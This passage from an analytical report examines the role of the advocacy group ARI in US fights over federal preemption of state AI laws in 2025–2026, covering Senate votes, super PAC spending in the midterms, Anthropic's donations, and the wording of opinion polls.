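The fight may have been closer than the final margin suggests, although ARI called the result a landslide. Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, he could see that he would lose, and his allies had nothing to gain from a recorded vote against popular state laws. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, and *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the vote, says he was opposing every amendment on principle. The same commentary quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents just after Blackburn withdrew, one short of the number needed. Davis replied that there were more. The outcome may therefore have depended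 on one or two senators the evening before the vote.

### Who got the credit

MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, published after the vote, lists the two coalitions, the petitions and the press conference. The list is accurate as far as other sources can confirm, and fairly modest, since MacKenzie also mentions governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups. But ARI could have done everything on the list without changing a vote.

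The press mostly credited people and groups other than ARI for the ban's defeat. Axios named governors, state legislators, attorneys general, conservative commentators, religious organisations, unions and more than 100 advocacy groups, but did not mention ARI. The Markup attributed the result to united Democrats and a small Republican rebellion, and quoted a consumer advocate who credited groups as varied as the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. AP described a victory for conservatives, including the Heritage Foundation, who distrust large technology companies. Bloomberg's report, which Accounting Today ran as *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, quoted Carson among the opponents celebrating but gave Blackburn the leading role.

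ARI may have had an effect even though most of these accounts don't mention it. The "state legislators" and "more than 100 groups" in Axios' list could well include people ARI helped to organise. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* cited the letter from 260 legislators without saying who was behind it. Coalition organisers often go unnamed, because a letter from state lawmakers is more persuasive if it doesn't seem to come from a lobbying group.

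The two accounts most favourable to ARI focus on Blackburn's reversal. IAPP's column says the letter from 130 organisations appears to have prompted it. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI and LawAI. Her public statement fits this explanation. She said the new text was unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most" and could let large companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". But her mention of conservatives also fits the possibility that the calls from Bannon and Davis influenced her, and she did not explain why the deal had failed when Politico asked.

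Much of the opposition would have existed without ARI. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, before the legislators did, and 17 Republican governors later asked for the provision's removal, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* records. The governors were especially hard for Republican senators to ignore, and one of them, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had been Trump's press secretary. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* announced a separate letter from more than 140 organisations while the bill was still in the House. Encode AI (2025), Common Sense Media and two youth and child-safety groups led another coalition of more than 140, two days before the letter that ARI helped to lead. These groups could probably have produced a similar final letter without ARI.

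Trump's silence also helped defeat the moratorium. His commerce secretary and technology advisers supported it, but he never publicly took a specific position on it, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted. Republicans could therefore vote against it without defying him.

On this evidence, ARI was one of perhaps half a dozen advocacy groups that made a difference at the end. The evidence comes mainly from the 48 hours after the Cruz deal, when opponents needed someone to read the new text quickly and explain its flaw to the right senator. LawAI seems to have done most of the reading. ARI, Encode and Common Sense Media had a coalition ready to spread the argument, which helped even if each group was replaceable.

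Transformer also doubted that this was a victory for AI safety in the narrower sense. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that spared laws on children and artists, and it guessed that a ban aimed only at bills like SB 1047 would have passed. That seems right, because the people who swayed Republican votes were worried about children, musicians and states' rights, and very few of them mentioned catastrophic risks. ARI could work with them because its agenda had always included current harms, but the alliance might not hold for a bill about the largest models.

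### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, sought to add it to the NDAA, the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. ARI publicised another letter from state lawmakers opposing the plan. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports more than 290 signers, but its breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280.

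Republicans made up 37 per cent of the signers, down from half in June, and the letter had support from 43 states, down from all 50. The organisers may have had less time to recruit, because Scalise's plan had become public only the week before. Opposing preemption may also have become harder for Republicans.

ARI also directed readers to NoAILawBan.org, a live tracker of lawmakers and other public figures who had publicly opposed the proposal. Like the Champions award, the tracker was a form of public credit and did not grade anyone.

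ARI was again one of many opponents of preemption. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress* announced a separate letter whose signers included Firefox maker Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Congress left preemption out of the final defence bill. No senator had to vote on the question, so there is even less evidence than in July about which opponents influenced the outcome.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money. TechNet called the order an important step, and the Business Software Alliance's *BSA Welcomes AI Executive Order's Call to Advance Federal Legislation* (2025) focused on the order's request for a federal law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress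 to pass the single national standard they wanted.

The order did force states to defend their laws in federal court. ARI's methods in 2025 depended on elected officials' worries about voters and allies at home, which federal judges don't share. Colorado quickly gave way. In 2024 it had passed the country's first comprehensive law on AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts that when the Justice Department intervened in a court case against the law, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked the law completely three days later, and Colorado's legislators began replacing it with a narrower one.

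## 2026: polls, election money and new preemption bills

By the time Trump signed his order, both sides of the preemption fight were raising money for the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supported light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

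Carson and Stewart founded Public First Action later in 2025 to oppose that network and support candidates of both parties who favoured AI safeguards. It is a 501(c)(4), like ARI, and has three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of an online election-spending tracker. The third, Public First, is bipartisan. Roll Call reported that the founders first hoped to raise $50 million. By 30 June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

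### Anthropic's gifts and ARI's independence

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate.

Separately, six Anthropic staff members gave the three super PACs $3.15 million of their own money, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's tracker. That was about a quarter of the $12.9 million the super PACs had reported raising when the tracker's figures were compiled. The Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future were also personal.

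The ban on using Anthropic's gifts in elections matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for Public First Action's educational work and let the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors other than Anthropic. Those donors are anonymous because a 501(c)(4) does not have to name them. Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors, but Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not. Transformer found Public First Action's secrecy ironic because the group wants AI companies to be more transparent. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors.

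ARI and Public First Action are separate nonprofits, but Carson is involved in both and they share much of their programme. Both support export controls on AI chips and oppose preemption unless Congress passes federal safeguards. Gastfriend is not one of Public First Action's founders, and his known election role is at the much smaller ARI PAC.

Anthropic's gifts therefore don't break ARI's rule against corporate money, but they weaken the impression of independence that the rule is meant to give, because ARI's president also helps run a group that has taken $40 million from an AI company. Digital Journal reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour the company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in political gifts from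 AI companies, executives and investors, a total that includes gifts from Anthropic, OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

The timing favours ARI, which proposed binding safeguards at federal contractors eleven months before Anthropic's first gift. Anthropic also argues that the rules it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and should not apply to smaller developers. A bill that Anthropic supported and ARI considered too weak would be a harder test. ARI does not seem to have explained how Carson would handle such a conflict, and its funding rule doesn't cover other groups that its officers lead.

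### What the money achieved in the midterms

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also advocated AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

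After that, the networks spent far less on close races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct election spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) warned against judging AI and cryptocurrency super PACs by their overall win rates, because they had backed many candidates who were always going to win. In competitive races, most of their money went to candidates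 who lost.

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some of their victories to anger about data centres. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so supporting safeguards evidently did not protect Public First's Republican candidates in a bad year for their party. Leading the Future also finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

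Doug Fiefia, an ARI ally who had spoken at its press conference against the moratorium, won his race for the Utah state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill earlier in the year, and he had made the AI industry's election money an issue in his campaign.

### The coalitions for and against preemption

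On 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity and 42 other organisations asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. In 2025 the group had left open whether a pause should bind the states, but now it clearly wanted one that did. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) mostly repeated the case for the 2025 moratorium, but added that companies would pass on to consumers the cost of complying with different state laws.

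The word "temporarily" was the letter's weak point. The coalition proposed no end date, and the internet tax law that Americans for Prosperity had earlier cited as a model had become permanent.

The signers included the trade associations NetChoice and CCIA, as well as Build American AI, which Leading the Future funds. Americans for Prosperity was therefore campaigning alongside Build American AI, although a shared letter doesn't show that either group directed the other.

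Americans for Prosperity was also the first signer of a letter that Independent Women (2026) published on 24 March. The signers urged Congress to adopt President Trump's new legislative framework for AI and asked for a consistent national standard, without describing it as temporary. They accepted that states should still enforce laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They also complained that activists were spreading fear of AI in state legislatures.

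In the House, Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In June, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against its preemption clause. ARI organised the letter with the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, according to a report by The Hill listed in ARI's *In the News*. State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the signers.

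MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* quotes the lawmakers' objection that the clause would override state laws "related to the development of any AI model" without federal rules to replace them. They feared losing laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, along with privacy and anti-discrimination protections. They also expected companies to use the clause in court to challenge laws that Congress had not meant to override.

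The training examples fit the clause as the lawmakers described it, because choosing training data is part of developing a model. The discrimination example fits less clearly, because a state can regulate how an employer uses an AI system without regulating how anyone built it. The clause's effect on such laws would depend on how courts distinguished use from development. The Hill described the draft as a national framework, so the lawmakers' real complaint was probably that its protections were too weak to replace the states' own.

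ARI, Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Design It For Us and Massachusetts Indivisible also collected thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. The petitions put pressure on Trahan in her home state, much as ARI had used Republican state legislators to reach Republican senators in 2025. In July, the FRONTIER Act included a narrower preemption clause, but the timing alone is not evidence that ARI's campaign caused the change.

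ARI also began to say more about the policies it wanted instead. In May it had asked the White House for mandatory tests of the most advanced models for cyberattack and weapons risks, security reviews as a condition of federal contracts, and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department. It released its own AI governance framework on 10 August. A month later, after more than a year of defending states' power to pass AI laws, it launched an initiative to promote AI policy in all 50 states. ARI would lobby for state AI laws, as Encode already did.

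Any preemption bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trahan's part in the draft suggests that preemption could return with support from both parties.

### ARI's polls

ARI aimed its main poll of the year at a Republican audience. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May, with a margin of error of four points. The White House was then considering an order on testing advanced AI, and several questions named Trump. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the full wording and results, so readers can separate the useful questions from the loaded ones.

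One question asked voters whether their own view was closer to Sacks' statement, "We've got to let the private sector cook", or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's, "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Bessent's won by 71 per cent to 12, with 17 per cent unsure. But the quotations are slogans, and only Bessent's mentions safety. A voter could easily agree with both, or choose Bessent's without wanting any particular law.

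Another question offered voters two approaches to risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, and 41 per cent chose government approval before release. Because both options require government review and the only alternative was "neither", adding the two figures together would greatly overstate support for such review.

The question about China was worse. It asked whether voters would support Trump negotiating an agreement in which he could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The agreement would also keep terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons and keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Seventy-seven per cent supported this. The question assumed that Trump would get everything he asked for and mentioned no concessions the United States might have to make, so the result is weak evidence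 of support for a real negotiation.

A better question gave voters three distinct choices. Seventy-one per cent wanted the law to require independent security tests for the most advanced systems, 17 per cent preferred voluntary tests by companies, and 12 per cent wanted no testing standards.

In Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, Gastfriend said voters wanted a policy that recognised AI's potential but took its risks seriously, and that the "safety-forward messaging" of some officials was "resonating". The three-choice question supports the first claim, at least for Republicans. The second claim goes too far, because a single poll can show that Republicans agree with statements from Trump and Bessent, but not that those statements changed anyone's mind.

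A survey from outside the lobbying fight also supports Gastfriend's first claim, though less strongly. In June and July 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 per cent said too little. Among Republicans, 58 per cent said too little and only 9 per cent said too much.

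In July ARI commissioned another Morning Consult poll, of more than 2,200 registered voters, on data centres. Seventy-one per cent favoured stricter rules or limits on building them. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 per cent in early spring to 61 per cent in the summer. These results are somewhat awkward for ARI, whose priorities have included easier permits for data centres.

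### Why polls on preemption disagree

Trade associations and their opponents could both cite polls showing large majorities for their position on preemption. TechNet hired Morning Consult to survey voters in June and November 2025, and announced after the first poll that 76 per cent preferred a single national policy. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) gives the November questions in full. Opponents could cite Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) and *Poll* by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life. Neither side sponsored the Annenberg survey or the Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

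| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national development policy, or 50 states with their own | 71% national, 29% states |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A budget provision preempting state AI regulation for ten years | 59% opposed |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | A provision in a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI | 57% opposed, 19% in favour, 24% unsure |
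| Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Whether federal or state governments should take the lead | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

Voters in TechNet's poll had to choose between one national policy and 50 state policies, "even if neither is exactly right", and could not answer "both" or "not sure". Morning Consult then gave them a long series of statements, nearly all favouring a national standard, and asked the question again. Support for a single policy rose only from 71 to 75 per cent, so the limited choice in the first question probably mattered more than the arguments that followed.

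The Institute for Family Studies asked about "blocking" states without mentioning any federal rules that might replace state ones. It also tied the proposal to a military spending bill, so some respondents may have objected more to that way of passing it than to preemption itself. Common Sense Media's question about the budget bill had a similar problem. The group also reported that 81 per cent agreed with the statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which is closer to a campaign slogan than a neutral question.

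Its most useful finding was that 73 per cent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Someone with that view could, without contradiction, choose a national policy in TechNet's poll and oppose the moratorium in Common Sense Media's. TechNet's own results are compatible with that view, since 70 per cent agreed that national standards would be crucial but could still let states address their own residents' concerns.

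Annenberg's result supports TechNet on one point, because far more people wanted the federal government to lead than wanted the states to. But a third were unsure, an answer TechNet's question had not offered. Fox News found no clear favourite when it also let voters choose the industry or the president. Neither Annenberg nor Fox News asked whether Congress should block state laws before passing its own rules, which was the main disagreement between ARI and the trade associations.
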